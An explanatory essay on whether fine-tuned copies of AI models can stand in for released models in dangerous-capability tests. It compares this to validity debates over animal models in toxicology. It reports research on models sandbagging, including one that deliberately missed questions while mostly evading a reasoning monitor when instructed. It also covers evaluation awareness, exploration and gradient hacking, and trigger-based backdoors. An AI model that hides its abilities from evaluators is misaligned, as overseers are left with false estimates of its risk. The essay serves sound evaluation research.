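# Can a fine-tuned copy of an AI model stand in for the deployed model in tests of dangerous capabilities?

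## The fine-tuned copy and the quantities it is meant to estimate

Dangerous-capability tests measure, usually before release, how well an AI model can do things that could contribute to severe harm, such as troubleshooting the production of a virus or breaking into a computer system. Developers use the scores to decide how to release a model and which safeguards to put around it. They often test a copy of the model that they have trained further, either to stop it refusing or to make it as good as possible at the dangerous task. They then apply the copy's score to the released model, which has not had this extra training. The score can be misleading because the copy may do better or worse than the released model would.

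A large language model is a neural network that uses a long series of arithmetic operations to turn text into a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine what the network computes, so copying the file of weights copies the model. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over an enormous amount of text to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. Later rounds of training turn this text predictor into an assistant. They include safety training, which makes it decline certain requests.

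Fine-tuning is further training that starts from the weights of an already trained model. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects demonstrations (prompts paired with good answers) and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. Both methods have weaknesses as ways to measure what a model can do, because demonstrations reflect the skill of whoever wrote them and reinforcement learning cannot reward a good attempt that the model never makes.

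To produce a tuned copy, a developer duplicates the model's weights, fine-tunes the duplicate and tests it, then releases the original to users unchanged. In practice, developers often depart from this procedure. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic took several snapshots of the weights during training. It ran the biology tests that tend to provoke refusals on an earlier snapshot without safety training, and other tests on the final model. A copy of that kind comes from the same earlier weights as the released model but lacks some of its later training.

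A deployed product also includes more than the model's weights. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Such safeguards can reduce what a user gets out of a model without reducing its capabilities.

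### Why the original's own score can mislead

The clearest reason to test a copy is that the original may refuse to answer. If a test marks refusals as wrong, a low score may reflect unwillingness rather than inability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's published account of that model's tests and safeguards, reports that the model scored 63.33% on 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on problems in making a biological threat. OpenAI's threshold for concern on this test is 80%, the score of the experts' consensus answers. If refusals and incomplete answers are counted as correct, the model's score rises to 90%. The difference is 16 questions, and the original's responses don't show how many of those it could have answered correctly. A copy that does not refuse would at least attempt them.

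Poor prompting also hides ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the ability a model shows also depends on tools, time, the user's expertise and scaffolds, the software that lets a model work through a task in many steps. Researchers use the word elicitation for any method of getting a model to show abilities it has but does not display by default, whether through prompts, tools or training.

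Finally, a model may score below its ability because of its training or as a strategy, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately missed. These results show that the model can sandbag discreetly when told to, but they don't show that it does so unasked.

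Some evidence suggests that current models treat tests differently from ordinary use. In behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's investigators examined the model's internal states and linked a sense of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. cheema (2026) discusses this figure in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and complains that Anthropic gave little idea of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audits examined how the model behaves rather than what it is able to do, so the 43% cannot be used to correct a capability score.

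### Two kinds of tuned copy

Developers fine-tune copies for two different purposes. One is to make the model willing to comply. A copy trained to comply with all requests, harmful or not, is called a helpful-only model. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a 2026 study from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, describes a simple way to make one, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on examples of compliance, with mathematics problems mixed in to preserve general ability. A developer can use a single helpful-only model for every test, rather than training a separate copy for each.

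Capability-specific fine-tuning trains a copy on the kind of dangerous task that the test measures. The developer divides the available tasks into a training set and a test set, trains the copy on the first and scores it on the second. The developer must train a new copy for each capability.

Joshua Clymer's Redwood Research essay, *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, gives a reason to train the copy directly on strategically important tasks. Helpful-only training on a broad mix of requests should remove a general reluctance to do harm, because the reluctance will show up during training and be penalised. But a model that sandbagged only on a few strategically important tasks might never do so during that training, and so might keep the habit. Training on those tasks is more likely to remove it, but also more likely to teach the copy something the original could not do.

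### Exhibiting, possessing and bounding

Whether that last possibility counts as an error depends on what one means by a capability. Greenblatt and colleagues give what they describe as an informal account. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. In their example of translating single words from French into English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the translations. If a suitable prompt exists but a developer or auditor does not know it, the capability is *hidden* from that party.

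Nobody can easily prove that a model lacks a capability, since a better prompt may always turn up. Fine-tuning is appealing largely because it replaces this endless search through prompts with an adjustment of the weights. But Greenblatt and colleagues explicitly exclude from their definition abilities that only a user with the weights or fine-tuning access could bring about. A copy's score can therefore be evidence that the original possesses a capability, but it does not measure possession directly.

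Much depends here on the word "reasonable", which has no sharp boundary. A prompt with three worked examples of the task falls somewhere between the translator and the dictionary. A model with web search could find the dictionary unaided, and then it seems fair to credit the ability to the model and its tools together.

Clymer's essay defines a capability as an upper bound on the score that a model will reach on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. It distinguishes two kinds of elicitation. *Human-bounding* elicitation sets an upper limit on what a person could achieve by prompting the model, giving it tools or fine-tuning it. *Generalization-bounding* elicitation sets an upper limit on what the model itself might do if some input in deployment triggers dangerous behaviour that the tests did not.

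The tests use substitutes for both the human attacker and the model. A red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, is a good substitute if it has more labour and skill than the attackers it represents. A hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch the likely pool of lone terrorists, but they do not outmatch everyone in the world who does machine-learning research, which is why Redwood Research doubts that a developer can bound the future risk of weights it has published. The substitute for the model is another model, built to behave as badly as the original plausibly might. Whether it is a good substitute depends on how training changes a network, so comparing headcounts does not help.

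### Four target quantities

Putting these distinctions together gives four different things that a copy's score might be meant to estimate.

*Ordinary-use performance* is how well the original does the task with the prompts, settings and refusals that typical users encounter. *The prompted ceiling* is the best the original could do under any reasonable prompt and set of tools, including prompts nobody has found yet. It corresponds to the capability the original possesses. For its August 2026 update of the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, to reflect the vast majority of use, and capability tests at maximum reasoning effort, to get an upper bound. Even maximum effort may not reach the ceiling. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI calls its capability results a lower bound because more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or other scaffolds might bring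 out more capability.

*Unforeseen-input performance* is what the original model might do, without being asked, when it encounters an unusual input in deployment. Generalization-bounding targets this quantity. The input could be an odd combination of documents in the middle of a long task, or a cue that the model treats as a sign that testing is over, so it may not look like a prompt that a tester would write.

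*The fine-tuning ceiling* is the highest capability someone could reach by training the deployed model further, either through a fine-tuning service or with direct access to the weights. It is central for models with published weights, but when a developer offers no fine-tuning and keeps the weights secure, it matters only if someone steals them.

### A worked example

Suppose a test has 100 tasks. The original model solves 12 by default and 35 with the best known prompt. A copy that the developer trained on similar tasks solves 50.

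The 50% figure may be right as an estimate of the fine-tuning ceiling, since an outsider with the same access could repeat the developer's training and get the same result. If anything, it is too low, because an outsider with better data or more patience might reach 60%. The same figure is more than four times too high as an estimate of ordinary-use performance.

The prompted ceiling is harder. It is at least 35%, but the three scores do not fix it. Suppose further that a better prompt exists, which nobody has found, and that under it the original would solve 45 tasks. The copy's 50% is then five points too high, and comparing the results task by task would show why:

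| Number of tasks | Original, best known prompt | Original, best possible prompt | Tuned copy | What happened in the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | solved | solved | solved | ability kept |
| 8 | failed | solved | solved | ability revealed |
| 12 | failed | failed | solved | ability taught |
| 5 | solved | solved | failed | ability lost in training |
| 2 | failed | solved | failed | ability still hidden |
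| 43 | failed | failed | failed | no ability |
| **Total solved** | **35** | **45** | **50** | |

The copy's score equals the prompted ceiling, plus ability taught, minus ability lost, minus ability still hidden: 45 + 12 − 5 − 2 = 50. A modest net error can therefore result from larger errors that partly cancel. If the training had taught seven tasks instead of twelve, the copy would have scored 45%, the correct figure, but only because the errors cancelled exactly. If it had taught none, the copy would have scored 38%, which is higher than the score with the best known prompt but still understates what the original can do. A developer therefore cannot treat the copy's score as an upper limit just because the copy outscores the original.

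In a real test, the developer doesn't have results for the best possible prompt, so they cannot separate the 8 revealed tasks from the 12 taught ones by counting. The error also depends on which quantity the developer wants to estimate. For the fine-tuning ceiling, the 12 taught tasks are not an error, because an attacker could teach them too. For unforeseen-input performance, 45% is a reasonable estimate if unusual inputs only unlock what is already in the weights, but it is too low if the model can also learn from material it comes across while working.

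A copy can also lose ability during fine-tuning, which is the least familiar of the three errors. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that fine-tuned models can respond to safety prompts with incoherent text, and that automated graders judge such text unreliably. They studied models fine-tuned for users' own purposes, not for dangerous-capability tests, but the same damage in a test copy would lower its score or make the score meaningless. OpenAI's helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra scored 0.35 on a protein-prediction test where the original scored 0.40, though a gap of that size on a single test could be chance. A copy made from an early snapshot may be less capable simply because it never had the original's last rounds of training.

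A copy can also fail a task because its ability is still hidden, in which case the skill remains in its weights and better elicitation could recover it. Refusals can survive the training meant to remove them. Anthropic reports that its helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, which it considered too few to affect the conclusions. Training on human demonstrations can also hide ability. Redwood Research notes that on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. A copy trained to imitate the humans might give up a strategy that suits it better.

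Fine-tuning can also raise the copy's score by teaching it abilities the original lacks, and some dangerous skills are very easy to teach. Clymer's example is a model that evades safety testing by misbehaving only when the year 2024 appears in its prompt. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could probably learn to do this from direct training, so success after such training would be almost no evidence about the original. The developer can reduce this risk by making the training tasks less like the test tasks. But a model that sandbags only on the test tasks might then still sandbag on them after training, and its score could understate the original's ability.

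## What toxicologists mean by a valid animal model

Toxicologists also depend on stand-ins. They dose rats with a chemical to learn whether it would harm people, and they usually cannot repeat the experiment on people to check. A rat may develop a disease that no person would get, or escape one that people do get. Toxicologists and researchers who study mental illness in animals have therefore debated for decades what a stand-in must share with its target before its results count as evidence.

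### Face, construct and predictive validity

The best-known criteria come from research on depression. In the 1960s, researchers mostly wanted quick, repeatable ways to screen drugs. A list of requirements from 1964 included speed and simplicity but nothing about the human illness. Belzung and Lemoine (2011), in *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders*, describe how later authors began to consider the illness itself. The most influential of them was the psychologist Paul Willner, who proposed three criteria in 1984.

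An animal model has *face validity* if it resembles the human disorder. For example, a rat that stops working for rewards resembles a depressed person who no longer enjoys anything. Willner wanted the resemblance to cover several features and to be specific to depression. He also wanted antidepressants to work in the animal only after repeated doses, or at least to work better then.

*Construct validity* means that the stand-in produces its result by the same mechanism as the original. If people lose pleasure because of a fault in the brain's reward system, the rat's indifference should come from the same fault. Willner took the idea from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who had asked thirty years earlier how to tell whether a psychological test measures what it is supposed to.

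*Predictive validity* means that the stand-in's results forecast what researchers later observe in the target. For Willner, who had drugs in mind, a good model of depression would respond to every effective antidepressant, across several different types, and to no ineffective drug. The drugs' order of potency in the model would also match their order in patients.

A model can meet one criterion without meeting the others. *Logical fallacies in animal model research* (Sjoberg, 2017) discusses a strain of rat that researchers use to study attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The longer these rats must wait for a larger reward, the more often they choose a smaller one, as patients do. Research on patients suggests that they dislike delay itself. But researchers can't explain the rules of the task to a rat, so they don't know whether the rats choose for the same reason. The rats' choices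 might instead reflect the size of the rewards or the gap between trials.

Predictive validity can also hold for some drugs and not others. *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry* (Pike, Lowther and Robinson, 2021) describes anxiety tests in which an animal must risk punishment to get a reward. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedative, reliably change the animals' behaviour, but SSRIs, a class of antidepressant, do not, although both relieve anxiety in people.

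van der Staay, Arndt and Nordquist (2009), in *Evaluation of animal models of neurobehavioral disorders*, distinguish a narrow and a broad sense of predictive validity. In drug development the term has roughly Willner's meaning, that the model correctly identifies treatments that work. More broadly, it covers any extrapolation of an experimental effect from one species to another, from the laboratory to the outside world, or from one time to another. The narrow sense has a practical weakness. Researchers can check a model only against drugs they already have, so a model they chose because it responds to old drugs may miss a new kind.

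Partly for this reason, van der Staay and her co-authors rank construct validity first and give face validity much less weight. They also point out that researchers validate an interpretation of the data rather than the animal itself. The same rat can be good evidence for one conclusion and worthless for another, and the same is true of a copy's score when it is used to estimate different quantities.

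Belzung and Lemoine expanded Willner's three criteria to five. They kept face validity, which in their version covers biological markers such as stress hormones as well as behaviour, and predictive validity, which covers the triggers of the illness as well as its treatments. In place of construct validity they put three narrower requirements:

- *Homological validity*: the researcher has chosen a suitable species and strain.
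- *Pathogenic validity*: the animal became ill through the same kinds of cause as people do, such as separation from its mother in infancy followed by stress in adulthood.
- *Mechanistic validity*: the same biological or cognitive process underlies the illness in both.

Pathogenic validity is the useful addition here because it concerns how the experimenter produced the result. A fine-tuned copy may succeed because it was trained on thousands of examples, which no ordinary user of the original model could supply in a prompt.

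Willner's criteria entered toxicology through tests for damage to the nervous system, which use many of the same behavioural tasks as psychiatric research. In *Roadbumps at the Crossroads of Integrating Behavioral and In Vitro Approaches*, Harry, McBride and colleagues (2022) apply all three criteria to such tests, including tests on cells in a dish. For cell tests, construct validity involves two separate questions: whether the test measures what it should in the dish, and whether that represents the process in a living body. Harry and colleagues consider predictive validity probably one of the most important criteria for human health but the hardest to establish, because scientists can seldom trace a person's illness to one chemical except in cases such as poisonings and exposure at work.

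Researchers use the term *translational validity* in two ways. For Pike and colleagues it is the sum of face, construct and predictive validity, and it measures how far a task given to both humans and animals is really the same task. Elsewhere it means that a result carries over from the test setting to outcomes in the world, which is close to what van der Staay and colleagues call external validity. The second meaning adds a separate requirement for capability tests, because a copy's score might exactly match the highest score that prompting can get from the original and still be poor evidence about whether anyone could use the original to cause harm.

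### The mode-of-action framework

Regulators have to decide about particular chemicals, so they need a procedure as well as a list of desirable qualities. They commonly use one developed by the International Programme on Chemical Safety, part of the World Health Organization. *New developments in the evolution and application of the WHO/IPCS framework* (Meek, Boobis and colleagues, 2013) defines a *mode of action* as a biologically plausible series of key events that leads to an effect. A *key event* is a measurable step that is necessary for the effect but may not be enough to cause it alone.

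Assessors then work through three questions, which van den Brand, Meerman and colleagues (2025), in *Refinement of a workflow for human relevance assessment of adverse outcome pathways*, set out in order:

1. Is the evidence strong enough to establish the mode of action in animals?
2. Can assessors reasonably exclude it in humans because a key event differs in kind?
3. Can they reasonably exclude it because of differences in amount, either in how the body handles the chemical or in how strongly the tissues respond?

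Assessors rely largely on dose and timing to answer the first question. A proposed key event cannot have caused the damage if it appears only afterwards, or only at higher doses than the damage does. Assessors also compare rival explanations from the start, instead of collecting support for a favourite.

The other two questions are about ruling out relevance to people, because regulators usually presume that what happens in the animal can happen in people. The European Union's *Guidance for the identification of endocrine disruptors in the context of Regulations* makes this presumption explicit for chemicals that disrupt hormones. To overturn it, a company needs substantial information, including evidence against other hormonal routes to the same harm. Meek and colleagues say that assessors can rarely rule out a mode of action in people because of a difference in kind between animals and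 people, and even more rarely because of a difference in amount.

A difference in amount between animals and people seldom settles whether the animal is a valid model. For example, cacodylic acid, an arsenic compound, causes bladder tumours in rats. The rat's body converts it into a product that kills cells in the bladder lining, and the regrowth leads to tumours. People seem to form less of this product, but human bladder cells in a dish are about as sensitive to it as rat cells. The mechanism is therefore still plausible in people at a high enough dose, and assessors can account for the difference in how much of the product forms when they estimate that dose.

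### Kidney tumours in male rats

The standard example of a difference in kind involves petrol and d-limonene, a substance in citrus fruit, which both cause kidney tumours in male rats. The International Agency for Research on Cancer convened experts to consider what such tumours mean for people, and published their conclusions in 1999 as *Species Differences in Thyroid, Kidney and Urinary Bladder Carcinogenesis*.

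The male rat's liver makes large amounts of a protein called alpha-2u-globulin, and its kidneys reabsorb about 35 milligrams of it a day. Kidney cells normally digest the protein, but some chemicals, or substances the body makes from them, fit into a pocket in the protein and appear to slow its digestion. The protein then builds up in droplets and kills cells. Neighbouring cells divide to replace them, and if this goes on long enough, tumours can form.

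Two experiments gave strong evidence that the protein is necessary. Rats of the NBR strain, whose livers do not make the protein, do not get the kidney disease when exposed to these chemicals. Ordinary mice are also resistant, but mice genetically engineered to make the protein developed the disease.

The experts then compared rats with people at the step where the chemical binds to the protein. Humans don't have this protein but do have related ones, and a related protein doesn't necessarily cause the disease. A mouse protein shares about 90% of its amino-acid sequence with alpha-2u-globulin but does not cause it. Two bulky amino acids help make the rat protein's binding pocket round and roomy, while the mouse protein has other amino acids in those positions and a long, flat pocket. When researchers tested one of the chemicals that bind to the rat protein on small proteins from men's kidneys,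 it did not bind specifically to any of them. Human urine also contains only about 1% as much protein as a male rat's.

IARC's experts concluded that there was no evidence of a similar mechanism in humans, and specialists still hold this view. The 2025 paper *Specific effects on kidneys relevant for performing a dietary cumulative risk assessment* treats the disease as having no human counterpart. The experts based little of their conclusion on human cancer data. Some studies had found about 50% more kidney cancer in people exposed to petrol, while others found no increase, and nobody had studied d-limonene.

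The experts did not need to settle every detail of the mechanism either. Ronald Melnick and Michael Kohn, who wrote a chapter of the report, suggested that the protein might instead carry the chemical into kidney cells, and that the chemical would then poison the cells. The group found no data to support this, but noted that the process would still occur only in male rats. Assessors can rule out a mechanism in humans without fully understanding it, provided that every serious explanation depends on the same thing that humans lack.

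But even if one mechanism is ruled out in humans, a chemical might still cause tumours in people another way, such as by damaging DNA. IARC's group therefore listed seven conditions for attributing a rat's tumours to alpha-2u-globulin, including that the chemical does not damage genes and does not cause kidney disease or tumours in females or other species. Of 40 chemicals and mixtures that produce protein droplets in male rats, only seven had met every condition. *Procedural application of mode-of-action and human relevance analysis*, which concerns styrene and lung tumours in mice, also distinguishes the mechanism from the chemical. Assessors judge whether the mechanism could occur in humans, and may use evidence unrelated to the chemical.

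### Surrogate proteins

Alpha-2u-globulin causes harm in the animal that people would not suffer. Biologic drugs, which are proteins and similar large molecules made in living cells, often present the reverse problem. A drug may be so specific to its human target that it has no effect in a rat. For example, the cancer antibodies rituximab, trastuzumab and bevacizumab do not bind to the rodent versions of their targets, according to *Efficient Selection of Antibodies Reactive to Homologous Epitopes on Human and Mouse*.

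The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline S6 (R1)* (2011) contains rules for choosing test animals that regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States have agreed on. A species is *relevant* if the drug is active in it because the animal has the drug's target. The agency discourages toxicity studies in other species because the results may be misleading. If no species is relevant, the company can engineer animals that carry the human target, or it can test a *homologous protein*, often called a surrogate, which is a related molecule that acts on the animal's version of the target as the drug acts on the human one. *Bench-to-Bedside Perspectives on the Development of Soluble TCR-Based Protein Biologics*, a 2026 review, still recommends using these alternatives only when no relevant species exists.

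Testing a surrogate is the closest thing in toxicology to testing a tuned copy, because the company gives the animals a related substance instead of the drug itself. Under the guideline, such studies can detect a hazard and help explain harms caused by too strong an effect on the drug's intended target, but they are generally not useful for estimating the size of the risk. The surrogate may differ from the drug in its impurities, in how the body absorbs and clears it, and in how it works, so the dose that harms a mouse can't be used to calculate the dose that would harm a patient. Because the study isn't meant to measure risk, the company may be able to use one treatment group and a control group instead of the range of doses that a normal toxicity study needs.

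A surrogate that has the right effect may still work differently from the drug it replaces. Eculizumab is an antibody that blocks an immune protein called C5. Researchers studied its benefits in mice using a surrogate that blocks mouse C5, but it is unclear whether the surrogate attaches to the matching site, and antibodies that attach to different sites on the same target can behave differently. If a drug already acts in one species, the European Medicines Agency recommends against adding a surrogate study in a second, because it would add nothing to the risk assessment.

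The same reasoning supports a limited use of fine-tuned copies of AI models. If a copy can troubleshoot the production of a virus, the developer has good reason to investigate whether the original can too. But the copy's score is a poor guide to how dangerous the original is.

The guideline also covers changes a company makes to a drug's manufacturing process between the animal studies and the trials in people. The company should show that the old and new versions are comparable in identity, purity, stability and potency, and sometimes run further studies. A developer that tests an early snapshot of a model and releases a later one makes a similar change, and could reasonably be asked for similar evidence.

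### The extrapolator's circle

All these procedures assume that someone can find out how the stand-in and the target resemble each other. Sjoberg warns of false analogy, the mistake of concluding from one shared property that two things share another. In *Brute Science* (1996), the philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks turned a similar worry into a general objection to animal models. They argued that evolution has given species different causal mechanisms even where their organs do the same job. Because the parts of a body interact, a small difference in one part can change how the whole body responds. Researchers could safely apply results from rats to people only if the two had no causally relevant differences, and evolutionary theory gives good reason to expect some. On this view, researchers can use animal studies to form hypotheses about people but not to confirm them.

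Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, named the resulting puzzle the *extrapolator's circle* in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). To know that a rat is a good proxy, a researcher must know that the chemical works the same way in rats and people, but someone who already knew how it works in people would not need to test it in rats.

Steel's solution is for the researcher to work out the mechanism in the animal, use general knowledge of both species to identify the steps where they are likely to differ in ways that matter, and compare only those steps. Comparing a late step is often enough. If everything earlier in the chain has to act through that step, and the step looks the same in both species, then earlier differences probably did not affect the outcome. The kidney research fits this pattern well. Scientists learned that the rat was a bad proxy by examining human proteins for one kind of binding,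 without having to give people d-limonene for decades and count tumours.

Steel's method is better at ruling a mechanism out than at confirming it. One missing step breaks a causal chain, but even when several steps match, there may be a difference somewhere nobody thought to look. The method also depends on knowing in advance where differences are likely, and for many mechanisms little is known about this. In 2025, van den Brand and colleagues wrote that assessors still lacked detailed, systematic guidance on how to judge human relevance and which data to consider.

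### Applying the ideas to tuned copies

Each of these ideas suggests a question about a copy and its original:

| Idea from animal research | Question about a tuned copy |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do its answers resemble the original's on tasks that both attempt? |
| Construct validity | Does it succeed by using abilities that the original already has? |
| Pathogenic validity | Could anything in deployment bring out the ability as the training did? |
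| Predictive validity | Does its score forecast what people later get the original to do? |
| Translational validity | Does the score correspond to harm someone could cause outside the test? |
| Mode-of-action framework | Does its success depend on something the original lacks? |
| Surrogate protein | Is the score evidence that a hazard exists, or of how large it is? |
| Extrapolator's circle | Can the developer check the copy without already knowing what the original can do? |

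A developer could also apply the regulators' presumption to a fine-tuned copy, assuming that the original model has any dangerous ability found in the copy unless there is good evidence that the fine-tuning added it. This would be a cautious policy for high scores, but a low score does not justify assuming that the original lacks the ability, since a copy can fail at tasks that the original could do.

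### Where the parallel fails

Rats and people have evolved separately for tens of millions of years, while a fine-tuned copy usually differs from its original by a round or two of training. That training typically keeps the network's structure and changes its weights only slightly, so LaFollette and Shanks's argument from evolution is much weaker against tuned copies than against rats. Overall similarity still doesn't guarantee a valid model, as the mouse protein showed by having a flat pocket despite a 90% match. A small change to the weights can also have a large effect on behaviour, and developers rely on this when they train a model to comply with requests it used to refuse.

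Developers can also test the original model, which toxicologists can seldom do with people. They can give the original and the copy the same tasks, compare their mistakes and examine what happens inside each network. This removes much, but not all, of the extrapolator's circle. When the copy solves a task that the original fails, developers cannot tell from the scores whether training revealed the ability or taught it. They need other evidence about the original, which is hardest to get for hidden abilities.

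The biggest difference is that developers alter the copy on purpose, often to raise the score they are measuring, whereas nobody bred male rats to get kidney tumours from citrus oil. The closest equivalent is the mouse that scientists engineered to make the protein alpha-2u-globulin. When it developed kidney disease, nobody concluded that ordinary mice were in danger. The experiment was informative about the protein because the scientists knew exactly what they had added. A developer who fine-tunes a model changes many weights at once and has no comparable record of which abilities the training added.

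## The argument that a tuned copy sets an upper limit

If fine-tuning reliably brings out every ability the original model has, the copy will do at least as well as the original, and its score will be an upper limit on what the original can do. The limit holds even if training also teaches the copy new skills, so a developer may not need to know which abilities the training added. The argument assumes that training destroys little ability and leaves little hidden.

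Developers want upper limits because they often need to show that a model cannot do something. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) shows how a developer could argue this for cyberattacks, and includes fine-tuning in its most demanding standard of elicitation. Prompts and tools alone are a weak basis for such a claim. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the instances of a common type of software flaw. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% when allowed several. They conclude that tests can set only lower limits, because nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is complete.

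### Hubinger's case for training before testing

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger had already argued that fine-tuning could do better. In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), he asks what testers must assume if a model might be trying to hide its ability.

Testers who only prompt the model must assume that it is not gaming the test. Nothing penalises a wrong answer, so a model that suspects a test can answer strategically. Even a model that is bad at recognising tests could do this by treating every situation as a test until it saw something no tester could fake, such as the factors of a number that is currently too large for anyone to factorise.

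Testers who use reinforcement learning train the model on the task before measuring how well it performs. They must assume no *exploration hacking*, in which a model deliberately avoids the successful attempts that training would reward.

Hubinger is most confident in supervised fine-tuning on data like the test data. Testers randomly split questions with known answers into a training set and a test set. The model cannot withhold the correct answers during training, because the testers supply them. To hide an ability, it would need *gradient hacking*, which means thinking in ways that steer how training changes its weights. Hubinger expects this to be very hard, since the model would have to predict how all sorts of changes to its weights would affect its thinking. He thinks testers can probably trust this method until models are well beyond human ability, except perhaps where a model can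 edit its own weights or record commitments in a database.

*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* offers indirect evidence that he is right about the difficulty. Researchers have tried to build models whose safety training survives further fine-tuning. With one method, they had full control of the data and the training process, yet several hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undid their work. A model that can influence only its own outputs and internal activity has less control over its training than they had. The comparison is weaker if researchers later find better methods, or if resistance that arises early in training lasts longer than resistance researchers add at the end.

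Fine-tuning could also make the copy's score much too high by teaching it new abilities. In *Password-locked models* (2023), Fabien Roger suggests looking for restricted forms of fine-tuning, such as training only a small part of the network, that bring out existing abilities without teaching much. Testers would first have to check that such a method still works on models whose hidden abilities they know.

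### Clymer's argument for helpful-only models

Clymer's Redwood Research essay, from 2025, breaks the argument into separate claims. For a helpful-only model, a developer would argue that:

1. It has listed the ways in which the model might underperform.
2. Training the model to comply with a broad mix of requests removes most of them.
3. The rest are unlikely.

The list might include sandbagging, a general aversion to harm, and imitation of people. A model that imitates people might respond to an unusual request with what a person would say instead of working out how to do the task.

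Broad training should remove a general aversion to harm, as long as it includes a few dangerous requests. But if the model sandbags only on a few strategically important tasks, that sandbagging may persist even as the copy's scores on everything else improve.

The developer therefore needs separate evidence that such narrow sandbagging is unlikely. One kind would be evidence that the model can't work out how to sandbag. In January 2025 Clymer thought models could barely reason this way, so prompting a helpful-only model was enough, but that judgement is out of date. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models can reason explicitly about holding back in training if they have enough information about the training. GPT-6 Astra can also miss questions on purpose, mostly undetected, when told to. Neither finding shows that models sandbag without being asked,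 but developers can no longer rely on models being unable to do it.

Developers can also look for suspicious patterns in the scores. A sandbagging model might fall below the trend set by its predecessors, or fail easy problems while solving hard ones. According to Clymer, failures stand out if a model sandbags on only a few tasks, while sandbagging on many makes training more likely to remove the behavior. But a low score is less likely to stand out when developers can't predict how good a model should be at a task.

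*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a limit on this sort of evidence. The proof concerns the ability to tell inputs apart, which a model needs for any task that depends on the difference. Someone who can distinguish two similar dialects can pretend not to, but someone who can't will eventually fail a thorough test. Similarly, if a model draws finer distinctions than its examiner does, it can answer as a weaker model would, and no test of its behaviour will expose an exact imitation. Mahran concludes that a developer who uses behaviour alone to argue that a model lacks an ability must assume the model is cooperating.

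The proof does not refute the case for fine-tuning, because training changes the weights, so the copy may cooperate even if the original would not. But if training does not remove the concealment, the proof also applies to the copy. The case for an upper limit therefore depends on whether training removes concealment.

### Training on the dangerous task itself

For capability-specific fine-tuning, the claims are about the training:

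1. If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it would also underperform on the training tasks.
2. The training signal penalises underperformance.
3. The penalty removes it, on the test tasks as well as the training tasks.

The link between training and test tasks is weak when there are few of them. Suppose a developer has ten kinds of puzzle, and the original model can solve 60% of the problems of each kind but deliberately fails most crosswords, scoring only 10% on them. The developer randomly assigns five kinds to the training set and five to the test set. Crosswords have an even chance of landing in the test set, in which case the training includes no crosswords and can't penalise the model for failing them.

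Suppose the crosswords do all end up in the test set, and training raises the copy's score on the other four kinds there to 75%. The last column below shows what might happen if the developer instead moved some of the crosswords into the training set.

| Test puzzles | Original's true ability | Original's displayed score | Copy trained without crosswords | Copy trained on some crosswords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
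| Crosswords | 60% | 10% | 10% | 75% |
| Each of the other four kinds | 60% | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| **Average** | **60%** | **50%** | **62%** | **75%** |

The copy trained without crosswords averages 62%, which is a correct upper limit on the original's true average of 60%. But its score on crosswords is 50 points too low. A developer who cared about crosswords would be badly misled and could not detect the error from the average.

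Hubinger's version largely avoids this because it splits individual questions at random instead of separating whole kinds of task. If a model deliberately failed 20 out of 1,000 questions, the chance that a random even split would put all 20 in the test set is less than one in a million. This protection requires a large bank of questions, so a developer with only ten elaborate tasks cannot rely on it.

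Even a random split leaves one difference between training and testing. In supervised training the copy learns from answers written by others, while in the test it continues its own text. Clymer, drawing on an argument by Roger, warns that a model that can recognise its own writing might imitate good answers in training and still underperform in the test.

### Demonstrators and graders

Training penalises underperformance only if the demonstrations are better than the model's feigned performance, or if graders can tell good work from bad. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* states that fine-tuning on demonstrations can guarantee that the copy reaches their level or the limit of its ability to imitate them, whichever is lower. If a copy trained on a chess grandmaster's moves still plays worse than the grandmaster, the original was probably below that level too.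 If the copy plays as well as the grandmaster, the original might have been far better, so the score sets no upper limit.

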